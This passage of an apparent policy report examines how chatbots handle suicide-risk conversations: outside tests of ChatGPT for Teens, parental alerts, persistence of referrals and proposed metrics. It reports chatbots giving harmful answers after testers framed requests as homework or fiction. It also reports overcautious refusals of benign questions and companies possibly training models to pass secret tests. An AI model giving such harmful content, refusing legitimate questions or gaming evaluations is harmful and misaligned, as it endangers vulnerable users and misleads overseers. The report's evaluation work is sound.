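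The answers to such questions could include much of what the state reports leave out. To explain how it monitors harm, company B might have to disclose whether it had ever searched for at-risk conversations that its classifier missed. If it had, the FTC could ask what it found; otherwise, the FTC would learn that the company did not know how many people it was failing to refer. But the orders cover only seven companies and focus on young users, and the answers go to the FTC rather than directly to the public.

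## Tests by outsiders, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can collect some figures that no law requires, because anyone can pose as a user. Testers who write the messages themselves know which conversations are at-risk, so they can count how often the chatbot offers help. They can also send the same messages to a rival product or a newer version. But they can't learn how often such conversations occur among real users, or what a company does with a conversation after its software flags it. The second unknown led to a dispute in October 2026 over whether ChatGPT warns parents when a teenager is in danger.

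### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

On October 7, 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The group's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers sent about half in July and August, before OpenAI launched the teen version, and the rest between August 25 and September 28.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. This could be a hotline, a specific medical or mental health professional, or a general medical resource. Testers sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, with these results:

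| Share of answers to the 201 prompts that... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| did at least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

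ChatGPT made 74% of warranted referrals after the launch, which is the source of the headline finding that it missed more than one in four. It had already missed 23% before the launch. The three-point increase amounts to about six of the 201 prompts tested in each period. It could easily be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time and the margin of error for the difference is roughly eight points. The fall in hotline referrals, from 33% to 23%, is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

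The headline figure covers many conditions besides suicide risk. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT offered some resource 88% of the time in both periods, below the 95% that the testers required for the most severe harms. It named a hotline on 77% of these prompts, down from 88%. Hotline referrals fell most steeply on depression prompts, from 63% to 3%, while those on substance use prompts rose from 4% to 58%.

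Whether the teen version did worse depends partly on what counts as help. The testers did not count advice to tell a parent or another trusted adult as a crisis resource, although ChatGPT gave this advice more often after the launch. A parent may be a more realistic source of help than a hotline for a 13-year-old, but the advice could be useless or harmful if the parent is abusive.

The testers also looked for unnecessary referrals. The psychiatrists had decided that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in answer to 27 of them, so its specificity on this small set was only 10%. A company could raise its score on the 201 prompts by adding a hotline to every answer, and only a test with harmless prompts would detect the unnecessary referrals.

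Before the launch, nearly every response to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a check on the user's immediate safety, but afterwards only 13% did. Clinicians ask such questions because the replies can change their view of the danger. This drop was one of the largest changes, and a referral rate would not show it.

The new settings may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two periods, as Common Sense Media acknowledged. The testers also did not calculate how often their raters agreed. ChatGPT did generally refuse to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and the clinicians who reviewed its answers considered much of the content sound.

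OpenAI rejected the overall picture, saying its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period studied (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). It gave no figures in that reply. If the increase was in the total number displayed, both sides could be right. Suppose teenagers had 1,000 at-risk conversations in July and 1,500 in September, after school had started. If the share with a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, the number of hotline notices would still rise from 330 to 345. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the monthly share of at-risk conversations that included a hotline.

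In nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw only two of the break reminders covered in OpenAI's report on teen use, both in conversations with more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions split across several chats. OpenAI's figure on how often users take a break covers only conversations with a reminder, so it doesn't measure how often reminders appear.

### No alerts from new accounts

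To find out what triggers an alert to parents, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. They posed as four fictional teenagers: one with suicidal thoughts, one who self-harmed, and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation included an explicit disclosure, but no parent account received an alert.

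Alerts did arrive during the longer tests. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account over several weeks, and the parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, 450 prompts from another account produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the relevant topics.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) took its headline from the second result. The number of prompts is a poor denominator for parent alerts. The psychiatrists thought 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, but a parent doesn't need 251 alerts about one child. Whether the parent receives at least one alert, and how soon, matters more, and by that standard the system worked on this account.

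OpenAI replied that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. It told the testers that linking takes about three hours, and later added this to its help pages. A company representative told Tech Times UK that OpenAI checks the parent's identity during that time to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. The company has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once the accounts are linked.

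The delay is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't fully explain the lack of alerts. Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some of the links were less than three hours old, but others were older and hadn't produced an alert either. OpenAI's representative also said that linking often takes much less than several hours, so some of the newer links may have been active too.

If there were four older links, the absence of alerts would be consistent with a system that warns parents in up to 53% of such cases, or up to 31% if there were eight. These limits assume that the accounts were independent, which is doubtful because testers used the same four characters.

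Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of accumulated history rather than on the severity of a message. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that alerts often fail, because longer tests also give the system more chances to send an alert. If ChatGPT sent an alert for one in every 125 serious messages, regardless of history, it would send about two over 251 such messages and usually none in a conversation with 20. The accounts that produced alerts also had paid subscriptions, while the new ones were free.

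### The test with four linked accounts

A second test, a week later, casts doubt on both explanations. News stories in late November reported that ChatGPT had given harmful answers to simulated 13-year-olds in four countries, citing figures from *Safety Not Found*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Harm. Some coverage calls this research and advocacy group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, its name until this year. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) relied on the group's announcement, while *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) described the method in more detail.

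The researchers set up one free teen account each in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Ireland. They linked each to a parent account and waited at least a day. Between October 13 and 16, they asked the same 30 questions from every account, each in a new conversation. Ten questions concerned suicide and self-harm, ten eating disorders, and ten substance abuse.

The testers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 tests where they had considered the first answer safe, often presenting the request as homework or fiction. By the end, 98 of the 120 tests (82%) had produced a harmful answer.

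The workarounds succeeded in 49 of 71 attempts, or 69%. The 82% is higher because it also counts the 49 harmful answers that needed no workaround. Neither figure measures how often ordinary teenagers receive harmful answers, because the researchers chose difficult questions and persisted. Both figures also combine three subjects. Half of the first answers about eating disorders were harmful (20 of 40), compared with 36% of those about suicide, self-harm and substance abuse combined (29 of 80).

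OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the group's method isn't applied consistently across AI products. The test covered only ChatGPT, so this objection is weaker than it would be against a ranking of chatbots.

The alerts varied by account even though the questions were the same. The UK and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish parent received a second one later. The US and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days. The table sets these results beside those of Common Sense Media:

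| Accounts | Subscription | Chat history | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US account, before launch | Paid | Weeks | Two, after three hours and three days |
| One US account, after launch | Paid | Weeks | Two, within an hour |
| More than a dozen new US accounts | Free | None | None |
| UK account | Free | Days at most | One |
| Irish account | Free | Days at most | Two |
| US and Canadian accounts | Free | Days at most | None |

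No single explanation fits every row. The UK and Irish results show that a free account can produce an alert without weeks of history. The linking delay can't explain the lack of alerts in the United States and Canada, because those accounts had been linked for at least a day. US accounts can produce alerts, since two of them did. With one account per country, the difference between the countries may also be due to chance.

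### Who could settle the dispute

OpenAI and the testers each hold part of the answer. Common Sense Media has the transcripts, the account names, and the times at which it linked the accounts and began each conversation. Only OpenAI can know when each link became active and what its system did with the conversation. Four outcomes are possible, and each points to a different problem:

| What OpenAI's records might show | What it would mean |
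|---|---|
| The link was not yet active | OpenAI is right about that account |
| The software did not flag the conversation | The classifier missed an explicit disclosure |
| The software flagged it, but nobody opened the case in time | The review team had a backlog |
| A reviewer read it and sent no alert | The threshold is higher than parents may expect |

OpenAI could look up the accounts without exposing any real teenager, because the users are invented and the testers control the accounts. If Common Sense Media agreed, OpenAI could publish the outcome for each account. The date of each conversation would matter, because alerts for eating disorders went live only on September 10 and earlier conversations on that subject could not have triggered one.

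In a further test, testers could answer part of the question without OpenAI's help by linking 40 accounts, waiting two days, and running the same scripts on free and paid accounts in several countries. They would learn how often alerts arrive, but not why some alerts fail.

Common Sense Media's testers ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days and found that ChatGPT never moved adult-registered accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13. According to Fried, OpenAI says its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, so the test may have been too short. A three-week test would show whether the company is right. Even if it is, a 13-year-old with an adult account could go two weeks without the full protections.

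### What happens after a user says no

Academic studies have often compared several chatbots under controlled conditions. In a study led by the research organization RAND, McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions directly and never gave direct answers to the highest-risk ones. But the chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between, where clinicians also make their hardest decisions.

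That study covered single questions and models that companies have since replaced. Judd and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 therapists and trainees to assess one open-source model, OLMo-2-32b, in longer exchanges. As a user gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. The researchers chose an open model so that others could investigate the cause, but far fewer people talk to it than to ChatGPT.

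By 2026, chatbots no longer differed much in whether their first reply offered a referral. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with a disclosure, based on the C-SSRS, of a wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or suicidal intent. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time. This fits Anthropic's own result that its models respond appropriately to about 99% of single messages with clear risk.

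The scripted user then declined the help. Each time the chatbot recommended it again, the user refused again, up to ten times. The researchers counted how many refusals each chatbot answered by recommending help again. The average was 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal at least half the time.

The study tested an older and a newer version of each of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version was less persistent in repeating referrals. In OpenAI's two pairs, persistence fell by about half. A company can therefore report better scores on its own tests while its newer models become less persistent.

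It isn't clear that this is a decline in safety. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be. Anthropic's multi-turn tests check whether Claude offers resources without being overbearing, so less persistence might raise Claude's score on them. McBain and colleagues, in a passage in Saltz and Leibowicz, describe referrals that end the conversation as a possible missed opportunity.

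How long a model kept repeating a referral also had little relation to how often it asked about the user's safety. The user changed the subject to medieval history after the tenth refusal, or after the first reply without a referral. Gemini 3.7 Flash then asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which had kept repeating referrals through about eight refusals on average, asked in 91%. The Claude models rarely repeated a referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal.

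Training for suicide prevention volunteers recommends finding out why a person doesn't want help, but the chatbots rarely did this. After users refused help, 8,818 replies urged them to seek it, and only 173 of those replies (2%) asked what was standing in the way. Someone who is afraid to call a hotline needs a different answer from someone who is put off by the cost of the call, and a chatbot can't tell which applies without asking.

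These results also show that the state referral counts could depend heavily on what counts as a "crisis referral", a term that is undefined. If every repeated recommendation counted, Gemini 3.7 Flash would make about 11 referrals before the change of subject in an average conversation of this kind, and Claude Opus 5.5 would make one. The two companies would then report very different totals even if their users were identical.

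### Why three tests gave such different results

In the autumn of 2026, one test found referrals in 74% of ChatGPT's answers, another found harm in 41% of its answers, and a third found referrals in nearly every chatbot's first reply. These findings don't contradict each other, because the testers used different messages and different standards. Two imaginary answers show how far the standards diverge:

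| Answer | Common Sense Media's referral test | Four-account test | 17-chatbot study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a hotline number and also information that enables harm | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gives safe advice to talk to a parent, but no other resource | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The first kind of answer appeared in the four-account test. Tech Times UK quoted the researchers as saying that responses frequently included warnings or crisis panels alongside harmful content. The researchers marked such answers as harmful, but a company that reported only how often a hotline appeared would count them as successes.

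The test messages also differed. In the 17-chatbot study, every conversation opened with a direct statement of suicidal thoughts. Common Sense Media's 201 prompts covered conditions from depression to psychosis, and many of the teenagers in them did not mention suicide. To be useful, a test result therefore needs to come with examples of the messages and the rule for passing.

### Shared benchmarks

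A shared benchmark could remove some of these differences, because it would test every chatbot with the same messages and the same grading rule. The most developed benchmark for suicide risk is VERA-MH. Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care through employers, created it and published the code. One AI model plays the user and another grades the chatbot.

Because everything is public, any outsider can check a score. A company can also run the test thousands of times before a release and adjust its model until the score is high. That might make the chatbot safer, since the invented users resemble real ones in some ways. But the comparison with clinicians showed that the grader misses some harmful answers, so the chatbot could reach a perfect score and still give them.

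MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps part of its AILuminate benchmark secret. The first version, released in December 2024, had about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including suicide and self-harm. Companies can practice on a public set of prompts, but the official grade is based on hidden ones. Specialized AI models grade the answers. Hidden prompts are harder to train for, but readers can't see which ones a chatbot failed. Each prompt is a single message, so the benchmark doesn't test how a chatbot responds when a user refuses help or reveals the danger gradually.

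MindBench.ai, a platform that psychiatric researchers are building with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, presents information on a product's privacy protections and conversational style alongside measures of its clinical reasoning. This could help a person choose a chatbot, but a good reasoning result doesn't show that an alert will reach a parent.

Benchmark designers could combine the advantages of public and secret tests by replacing some prompts each year and publishing the ones they removed. Readers could then inspect the prompts used to test earlier models, and a model trained for those prompts would probably do worse on the new ones. To compare scores across years, the designers would have to run at least one unchanged model on both sets. Otherwise, a lower score could just mean that the new prompts were harder.

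Clinicians would still have to choose a grading rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash will do well on a benchmark that rewards every repeated referral, while the Claude models will do better on one that rewards questions about safety. Clinicians have to choose before the results are known, because otherwise a company could support whichever rule favors its own product.

### From invented users to real ones

Every test described here used invented users, and scripts can make them less realistic. In the 17-chatbot study, the user declined in the same words no matter how warmly or clumsily the chatbot replied. A real person might explain, soften or leave. The researchers gave up some realism because a fixed script let them compare the chatbots fairly. They suggest that invented users with an age and a history might bring out different behavior.

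Short tests can also make a chatbot look better than it is. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that several products gave appropriate, apparently scripted answers in brief exchanges but performed much worse in longer conversations. The first answers in the four-account test all came at the start of a new chat. If ChatGPT now follows the same pattern, the 41% figure would understate the problem for a teenager who has been talking for hours. The difficulty of the questions would make it overstate the problem, so the figure can't be adjusted for either effect.

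Companies often object that testers left out part of the product. After the November 2025 assessment, one company told Education Week (2025) that the testers had not considered its crisis hotlines, break reminders and parental notifications. This objection is strongest against tests run through a developer interface, which programmers use to build their own products on a model. The 17-chatbot study used such an interface, with no system prompt. On Claude.ai, the crisis banner might have appeared after the first disclosure, but probably not again after each refusal, because of the two-hour gap between banners.

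Results from different interfaces can also be mistaken for a trend. For *Fake friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also ran the four-account test, sent many of its prompts to ChatGPT's model through the developer interface. It classified more than half of 1,200 answers as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The 41% from 2026 came from the consumer product, with teen accounts and different questions. The drop may reflect better safeguards, but it could also come entirely from the change in method.

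Developer interfaces let researchers run thousands of conversations in a few weeks and specify exactly which model they tested. On the consumer product, a company can change the model or its instructions without telling anyone, and it may show different versions to different people on the same day. During one of Common Sense Media's conversations about psychosis, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two answers from a new version the user preferred. Two testers with identical accounts could therefore get different results without either making a mistake.

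Frequent updates also let companies respond to criticism by saying that the tests are out of date. Meta told Education Week that the November 2025 tests took place before it introduced important updates for teenagers. That may well have been true, but nobody could confirm an improvement without repeating the tests. Common Sense Media's before-and-after design is valuable for this reason, even though it can't separate the effect of the teen settings from that of other changes. Testers who repeated a fixed set of conversations every month could see roughly when a chatbot's behavior changed and ask the company what it had altered that month.

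## Which metrics pass the three tests

Outside tests can't show how often chatbots fail real users, so several groups have asked the companies for figures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked for such figures in *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023. They wanted companies to explain, for each kind of harmful output, how they define and detect it, how often users encounter it, how they enforce their rules, and how well their safeguards work.

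They considered this practical because a company can estimate a frequency from a small sample. For suicide risk, the sample has to be much larger because at-risk conversations are rare. But their proposal to have software find the conversations on a subject and experts judge the answers still makes sense. They pointed out that software can't do the whole job, since a product that recognized all its own harmful answers could avoid giving them.

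*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) presents a template with 100 indicators for AI models in general. The template keeps one strength of social media transparency reports, which put information in one place under predictable headings. To fix those reports' weaknesses, it would have every company report the same indicators, chosen by someone else, with a stated method. Bommasani and colleagues also expected the template to lower costs where several laws require overlapping information.

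More recent requests concern mental health directly. In August 2026, Common Sense Media asked how well age detection and parental alerts work. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants at the Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop broadly agreed it is not enough for companies to grade themselves by their own rules. The participants wanted shared benchmarks and a trusted third party to store sensitive conversations for researchers.

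None of these proposals includes formulas for suicide-risk metrics. The table below gives a formula for each of eight candidates and shows whether the metric passes the three tests.

| Metric | Formula | Verifiable | Comparable | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | At-risk conversations with a failing response ÷ all at-risk conversations | By an auditor with access | With shared definitions and severity levels | Yes |
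| Miss rate | At-risk conversations not flagged ÷ all at-risk conversations | By an auditor with access | With shared definitions | Only beside false alarms |
| False-alarm rate | Conversations without risk that the system flags ÷ all conversations without risk | By an auditor, and partly by testers | With shared definitions | Only beside misses |
| Effect of length | Share of answers that fail late in a chat − share that fail at the start | By testers | With shared scripts | If both shares appear |
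| Alert delivery | Parental alerts delivered within an hour ÷ alerts due | Partly by testers | Among companies with similar alerts | With the share of linked accounts |
| Help after a referral | Users who reached help ÷ users who saw a referral | Hardly | No | Potentially the most |
| Serious incidents | Confirmed incidents ÷ at-risk conversations | Only as a minimum | No | As cases, not as a rate |
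| Held-back test | Failed test conversations ÷ all test conversations | Yes | Yes | Partly |

### Failing responses

The failure rate is the most useful of the eight metrics for a regular report because it measures what the chatbot did for real people at risk. Trained readers find the at-risk conversations in a weighted sample of traffic and check the chatbot's answers against a written standard. Only the company, or an auditor with access to the conversations, can repeat the measurement.

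A company could lower its failure rate by widening its definition of risk. Suppose it has 1,000 conversations at levels 4 and 5 of the C-SSRS, where people express intent, and 50 of them contain a failing response, a rate of 5%. If the company adds 9,000 conversations at level 1, of which 90 contain a failing response, the rate drops to 1.4% although nobody gets a better answer. Separate rates for each level of risk would expose this. The metric also needs at least two categories of failure, because an answer that encourages self-harm is much worse than one that omits a hotline.

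Rates by age group and language would show whether some users get less protection than others, but the samples quickly become small. If a company finds 20 at-risk conversations in Spanish and none contains a failing response, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The company should therefore publish the number of conversations behind each rate and combine several quarters when that number is too low.

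### Misses and false alarms

Neither a company's miss rate nor its false alarm rate means much without the other, because the company can reduce misses to zero by flagging every conversation, or false alarms to zero by flagging none.

Reviewers can't estimate the miss rate precisely from a small sample of unflagged conversations. If they read 10,000 and find nobody at risk, up to three in every 10,000 unflagged conversations could still involve someone at risk. If the company correctly flags eight in every 10,000 conversations, its miss rate could then be anywhere from zero to 27%.

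A company could also leave hints and ambiguous cases out of its definition, or calculate the miss rate from conversations somebody had already flagged, as some platforms in the EU probably did. An auditor would need to see how the company drew its sample.

The miss rate matters most for interventions that depend on a flag, such as an alert to a parent. It is less informative about the chatbot's answers, because a chatbot can respond well to a person the classifier missed, as Ash usually did.

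For false alarms, precision is the easiest figure to calculate but a poor one for comparing companies. It depends on how many users are at risk, as this example of one classifier in two products shows:

| | General chatbot | Mental health app |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of at-risk conversations | 0.1% | 1% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False alarms per 1,000 conversations without risk | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 44% | 89% |

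The app appears twice as accurate only because more of its users are at risk. Both have the same number of false alarms per 1,000 conversations without risk, so that figure is better for comparisons. Precision is still useful for planning because it shows how much of the reviewers' time goes to false alarms.

Companies should report false alarms separately for each intervention. An unneeded banner is a small nuisance, but an unneeded alert reveals something private to a parent, who may be contributing to the child's distress.

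Outsiders can check for some false alarms by sending chatbots harmless messages. Saltz and Leibowicz report that in the RAND study of three chatbots, Gemini would not directly answer how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT gave no direct answer when asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A system that treats such questions as dangerous may turn away people who are looking for help.

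### Long conversations

OpenAI has found that its safeguards weaken over long conversations, and Common Sense Media found the same problem when it tested several chatbots in 2025. To measure this, a company or tester has to calculate the rate of failures per answer rather than per conversation. If every answer has a 1% chance of failing, a conversation with five answers has a 5% chance of containing a failure, and one with 50 answers has a chance of about 40%. The rate per conversation rises eightfold even though the chatbot is no more likely to fail at the end of a conversation than at the start.

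Real conversations are also a poor basis for comparing short chats with long ones, because people who talk for hours may be in more danger than people who leave after a minute. A tester can remove that difference by sending the same message indicating a risk of suicide or self-harm at the start of one chat and after 100 ordinary messages in another. Anyone with an account can run this test and use the same scripts on every product.

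Readers need the failure rates both at the start of a chat and after 100 messages, because the difference alone can make a chatbot that is bad from the start look good. If 10% of its answers fail at both points, the change is zero, which looks better than a rise from 1% to 3%. A company could also cut chats off at a fixed length, but users would open new ones. The test scripts should include a user returning the next day, because chatbots with memory can carry a harmful line of thought from one chat into the next.

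### Alerts to parents and the example of 988

An alert that arrives three days late may be no better than no alert. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline shows how a service can report both delivery and delay. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) gives these figures for July 2022 to September 2025:

| | Share answered | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | rose from about 83% to about 90% | 31 to 39 seconds |
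| Texts | between 82% and 100% | 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes |
| Chats | between 70% and 99% | 27 seconds to more than 4 minutes |

The share answered is the percentage of people routed to a crisis center who reached a counselor. *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, a page by SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line, explains that the wait is measured from when the system routes a person to the service they chose, and continues if the system moves them to a backup center. The average wait covers only people who got an answer. Someone who gives up after ten minutes lowers the share answered but doesn't lengthen the average, so readers need both figures.

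National averages hide large differences between states, which answered between 57% and 100% of calls in September 2025. The *988 In State Monthly Report* (2026) from Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network, includes a glossary and lists the calls it leaves out. States can also present their main results on a single page, as in the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026), which shows that the state's answer rate rose from 68% in July 2022 to 93% in June 2026, while the average wait fell from 46 seconds to 17.

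GAO, an outside body, also checked the national data for missing and wrong entries, compared the data with published figures, and judged the data reliable enough for its review. A later GAO review found that waits for texts and chats varied widely during fiscal year 2025, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026).

An AI company could likewise publish the share of due parent alerts that arrived within an hour and the median delay, counting undelivered alerts as the longest delays. It would also have to say when it starts measuring the delay. If a teenager writes an alarming message at 8:00, the software flags it at 8:05, a reviewer opens the case at 10:00, and the parent receives the alert at 10:10, the delay for the family is 130 minutes. The company could report it as ten minutes by counting from when the reviewer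 opened the case.

Deciding which alerts were due is harder. The company sets the criteria, and it could report almost perfect delivery by making them very narrow. It should therefore publish the criteria and have people read a sample of unflagged conversations from linked accounts.

Testers can check alert delivery with their own linked accounts. Common Sense Media received two alerts after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and neither gave the time of the conversation that triggered it. Parents would want to know that time, and it would help testers measure the delay. In the group's tests of mental health apps for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps are much smaller than ChatGPT, but they show that a service can contact parents faster than a one-hour target requires.

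The delivery rate covers only linked accounts, and teenagers can unlink theirs at any time. It should therefore appear next to the share of teenagers with a linked account and the share of alerts that turned out to be unnecessary.

### What people do after a referral

A company could ask users a week after a referral whether they had contacted anyone, since clicks on a hotline link don't show whether they reached a counselor. But few people may reply. Suppose the company asks 1,000 users, 100 answer, and 40 say they reached someone. The company could report a success rate of 40%, but the true share could be between 4% and 94%. The company could also raise the figure by surveying only people who clicked the link. A helpline could check part of the result by counting the people who arrive through the chatbot's link, but it would miss those who dial the number themselves.

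The survey should also count people who told a friend or relative, because not calling a helpline isn't always a failure. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital, and that members of some minority groups face a higher risk of police violence during an emergency response.

Companies would learn more from experiments that give every user help but randomly vary its form. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on "warm handoffs", in which a provider connects a patient directly to the next service. These worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A company could test whether users are more likely to reach a counselor if the chatbot stays with them while they make contact. The results would be worth publishing as research, along with the survey response rate, but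 they would be unsuitable for ranking companies because survey designs differ.

### Serious incidents

A serious incident could be a death, or an injury that needs medical care, after a conversation in which the chatbot gave a failing response. This definition does not require proof that the chatbot caused the harm, because a company could dispute causation for years.

Incident counts are hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that these counts mix how often people report harm, how many people use the product, and how often use leads to harm. To separate these factors, the researchers first define which conversations they are studying, which events count as harm, and what period they cover. They then estimate the number of conversations and the number of harmful events separately.

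They applied this method to conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, to find out how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behavior or failed to discourage them. No public source had complete counts of these conversations or of the chatbot's failures.

Incident databases were a poor substitute. The AI Incident Database, which collects news reports, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the number of harmful events in those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries account for the jump, and one of them concerned OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The total therefore depends partly on what companies disclose. A similar database run by the OECD had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three were individual cases after duplicates and general articles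 were removed.

Mengesha and colleagues then made their own estimate from indirect sources:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a failure | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Implied failure rate | 60% | 33% |

The number of failures rose by two-thirds while the failure rate fell by almost half. A reader who saw only the count would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user.

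The levels are almost certainly too high, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's scores on deliberately difficult conversations. The trend may also be too favorable, because OpenAI chose test cases that its earlier models had handled badly. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues gave a probability of only 59% to their conclusion that use rose while the failure rate fell.

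Current laws won't fill the gap. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. California's law on the most advanced AI models covers catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over AI, as does a similar New York law that starts in 2027. Neither law requires companies to tell the public about these incidents, and one user's suicide would probably not qualify under either.

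Even with a common definition, a company could keep its count low by making incidents hard to report. The counts are also small, so a rise from four incidents to eight could easily be chance. Families, courts and journalists can show that a company left out a case, but not that its list is complete. It is therefore more useful to report each incident with an account of what went wrong and what the company changed than to publish a rate. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that measuring harms this private requires surveys and data from the companies.

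### A held-back test on the live product

An independent organization could write test conversations, keep them secret, and run them on the product the public uses, with its banners, alerts and teen settings in place. Only some of the invented users would be at risk. Clinicians would agree on the grading rule before anyone saw the results.

Such a test would need about 1,050 conversations with each product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 5% and 8%.

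The test scripts are hard to keep secret because every test message passes through the company's servers. A company that identified the testers' accounts could read the scripts and train its model on them. The testers should use each script for only one round and then publish it. They could also use accounts with months of ordinary history, which would make the tests harder for a company or a model to recognize.

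The testers also need secure funding. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. The group still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, and OpenAI could comment on the draft but not control its content. A permanent testing organization would be more secure if no company could withdraw its funding after a bad result.

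Outsiders can run a held-back test or measure the effect of length, and compare the results, without any company's cooperation. But both metrics rely on invented conversations, which can't show how often real ones fail. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor wanted usage data. If a company's test score improves for two years while its failure rate in real conversations stays the same, the company has probably learned to pass the test.

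### The case against public figures

Publishing a performance figure can make performance worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in the two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons had shifted toward healthier patients. Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania had been 4–5% less ill in the year before surgery, relative to the trend in other states, judged by their earlier hospital stays and costs. Heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier. In a survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

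Sicker patients had worse outcomes as a result. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The report cards also had benefits, since more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the harm was greater, at least in the short run. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* (2002) says school performance reports raise the same problem.

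Other studies had found large improvements after New York's report cards, but they looked only at people who had surgery. That group's death rate can fall just because surgeons turn away the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues avoided this error by following everyone who had a heart attack.

A chatbot can turn people away by showing a hotline number and ending the chat. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that this may cause harm by abandoning the user in a crisis. If a company counted failures only in conversations that continued, ending at-risk chats would improve its record. The failure rate therefore has to include every at-risk conversation, however it ended, and the standard should count an abrupt ending as a failure.

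Two of the problems with the surgeons' figures would be smaller for chatbots. Doctors could select patients by signs that the official data did not record, whereas an auditor with the full transcript has most of the information the chatbot had. Each surgeon also had few patients, so a handful of unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation. Failure rates from thousands of conversations would be steadier, although counts of serious incidents would fluctuate just as much as the surgeons' figures.

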